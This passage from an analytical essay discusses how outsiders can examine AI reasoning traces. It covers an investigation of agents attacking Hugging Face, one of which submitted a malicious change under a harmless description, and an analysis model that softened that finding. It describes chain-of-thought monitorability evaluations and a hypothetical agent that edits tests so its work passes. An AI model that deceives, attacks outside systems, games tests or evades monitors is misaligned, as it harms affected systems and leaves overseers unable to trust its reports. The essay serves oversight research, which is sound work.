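The investigators chose the quotations with help from the analysis agents. Their private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property. The others appear as paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets where the investigators weren't sure what the agent meant. So readers still get a summary of most excerpts, although the people who wrote it had seen the originals.

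Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to use AI to read most of the material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then said that the first might have exaggerated the problem. A developer's summarizer could soften a trace in the same way, but here people had the raw text and could catch the softening, at least where they looked.

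OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. The investigators could not ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fitted a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They could not query the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They therefore could not run the most informative experiments, such as rerunning an agent with a sentence that explicitly banned attacks on outside systems.

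OpenAI called the investigation independent. Wijk and colleagues did write the conclusions, but OpenAI controlled the scope and the data and could remove any non-public information. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. Nobody can reread the transcripts without OpenAI's permission to check whether someone without that worry would have described the agents differently.

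### What OpenAI has measured on its own models

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. The evaluations are of three types, all of which compare the monitor's verdict with something the researchers can establish independently. The invoice versions in the table are invented.

| Type | What the researchers know | Invoice version |
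|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They changed one thing in the model's surroundings, and its behaviour changed | The prompt mentions a tight deadline, and the monitor has to spot that this led to the edit |
| Process | Experts have listed the few valid ways to solve the task | There are two ways to repair the loop, and the monitor has to tell which one the agent used |
| Outcome-property | They can measure some property of the result | The test file has changed, and the monitor has to tell this from the trace |

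A similar test of recognition would need an independent record of what the agent represented, which none of the three types provides. They can show that a trace is informative about causes, steps and outcomes, which makes it more plausible that the trace is also informative about recognition.

OpenAI's main score, G-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the edited tests and clears 80% of the honest runs would score 0.72, while one that flags every run would score 0.

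OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, and were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasoned more could be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasoned less. Monitorability did not fall much over two large reinforcement learning runs, and it rose in the early stages.

The results varied by subject, however. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can see reasoning about sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. Working out what would please a user takes little calculation, as does noticing an unwanted edit, so the invoice agent may resemble this test more than the average.

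OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with their original reasoning still in context. The monitors then did better, especially when the models had at first reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitors could read only the follow-up answer and not the reasoning behind it. An outsider who questions the invoice agent afterwards gets the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, so she can use only the weaker version of the method.

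For comparison, OpenAI tested three models from other developers that give access to full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Anyone can run similar tests on the Kimi and DeepSeek models, which have open weights, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 Thinking and its other closed models.

Nine months later, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the substantial decrease in monitorability that Davies and Bearman quote. The December study had looked at only two training runs, and OpenAI had warned then that much larger runs could still harm monitorability. Outsiders can't verify the decrease, since the summaries they get may have changed too. But a company has little reason to invent an unflattering result about its flagship model, so I would believe this report more readily than a claim of improvement that outsiders also couldn't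 check.

### Proposals for wider access

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers systematically log such incidents and examine the most serious ones for the motives behind them, according to the news site The Decoder. Independent researchers would ideally conduct or at least review these investigations. The proposal would help with spectacular failures, but an agent that quietly edits a test would rarely qualify for investigation, so studying that behavior requires more routine access.

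#### Vetted researchers

A developer could admit researchers who apply with a specific question. Anthropic (2026) ran a pilot of this kind with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered each one for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages, never the raw conversations. Anthropic could review their findings for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules, but otherwise the groups could publish what they liked.

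The same system could in principle run over reasoning traces. A researcher might ask, "Before editing the test, did the agent write that the user would not want this?" and receive a percentage. No trace would leave the company, so the objection about distillation would mostly disappear.

In the pilot, Anthropic also found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying text. The researchers practised on a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's. Practising on traces from open-weight models could fail in the same way. A researcher who received a few hundred raw traces as well as the percentages could check how well the question worked. Anthropic also found the programme slow and expensive to run, and hasn't decided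 whether it can scale it up.

#### Published retention rates

Publishing retention and addition rates for summaries would take much less effort, and would help every outsider who has only summaries. About 600 raw traces would be enough, if the model admits in half of them that an edit was unwanted. If the summaries kept 120 of the 300 admissions, the retention rate would be 40%, give or take about 5.5 points. If no summary of the other 300 traces added an admission, the addition rate would probably be below 1%.

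Two percentages would give a rival nothing useful to train on, but they would go out of date whenever the developer changed its summarizer. They would also apply only to the kinds of task the evaluator tested, and a developer could tune its summarizer to those tasks. The developer could address the first problem by stating which version of the summarizer wrote each summary, and the evaluator could limit such tuning by keeping her tasks private.

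#### Reading rooms and embedded evaluators

In a secure reading room, approved researchers would read traces on the developer's premises without taking copies away. The Hugging Face investigators worked in roughly this way, writing a partial draft at OpenAI's offices that OpenAI then sent to them. Transcripts of millions of tokens made the arrangement difficult, but an invoice study would be much smaller. If 400 traces averaged 500 words, two people could read all 200,000 words in a few days without having a model do it.

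Reading rooms would also let a second team recode the same traces, a check that none of the three investigations above reports. But the developer would still decide who comes in and which traces they see, and it would have to find staff to supervise the visits. If quotations were limited, the public would have to rely on the researchers' counts, though the researchers could publish their coding instructions to show what they had counted as an admission.

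Evaluators embedded in a company would have longer access than visitors. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator who stayed through a model's training could see whether the developer had begun to penalize admissions of cheating, which a visitor couldn't establish from finished traces. But people who work inside a company for months depend on it for their access and may come to share its outlook. Whether embedded evaluators help outsiders depends mostly on what they can publish without the company's approval.

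#### Legal duties

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security that covers the most powerful models. In it, signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including chains of thought if available. The company selects the evaluators by criteria it has to publish, and it can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings as long as they meet certain conditions. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

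The code is voluntary, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. It also ties access to assessing the most serious risks, so a study of edited invoice tests might not qualify. The words "if available" leave it unclear whether a company that returns only summaries must hand over the raw text.

Evaluators now have to consider whether a harsh report will lose them their next invitation, and a binding duty would remove that pressure. But companies may share more voluntarily than under compulsion. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice and gave them far more data than it had at first, and METR sees value in trying out evaluations without the friction of formal oversight. A company under a legal duty might give evaluators only what the law required, and judging by the first 285 transcripts, that could be badly incomplete. To be useful, a duty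 would have to give evaluators raw traces, enough records to check that the set is complete, and the right to publish conclusions the company dislikes.
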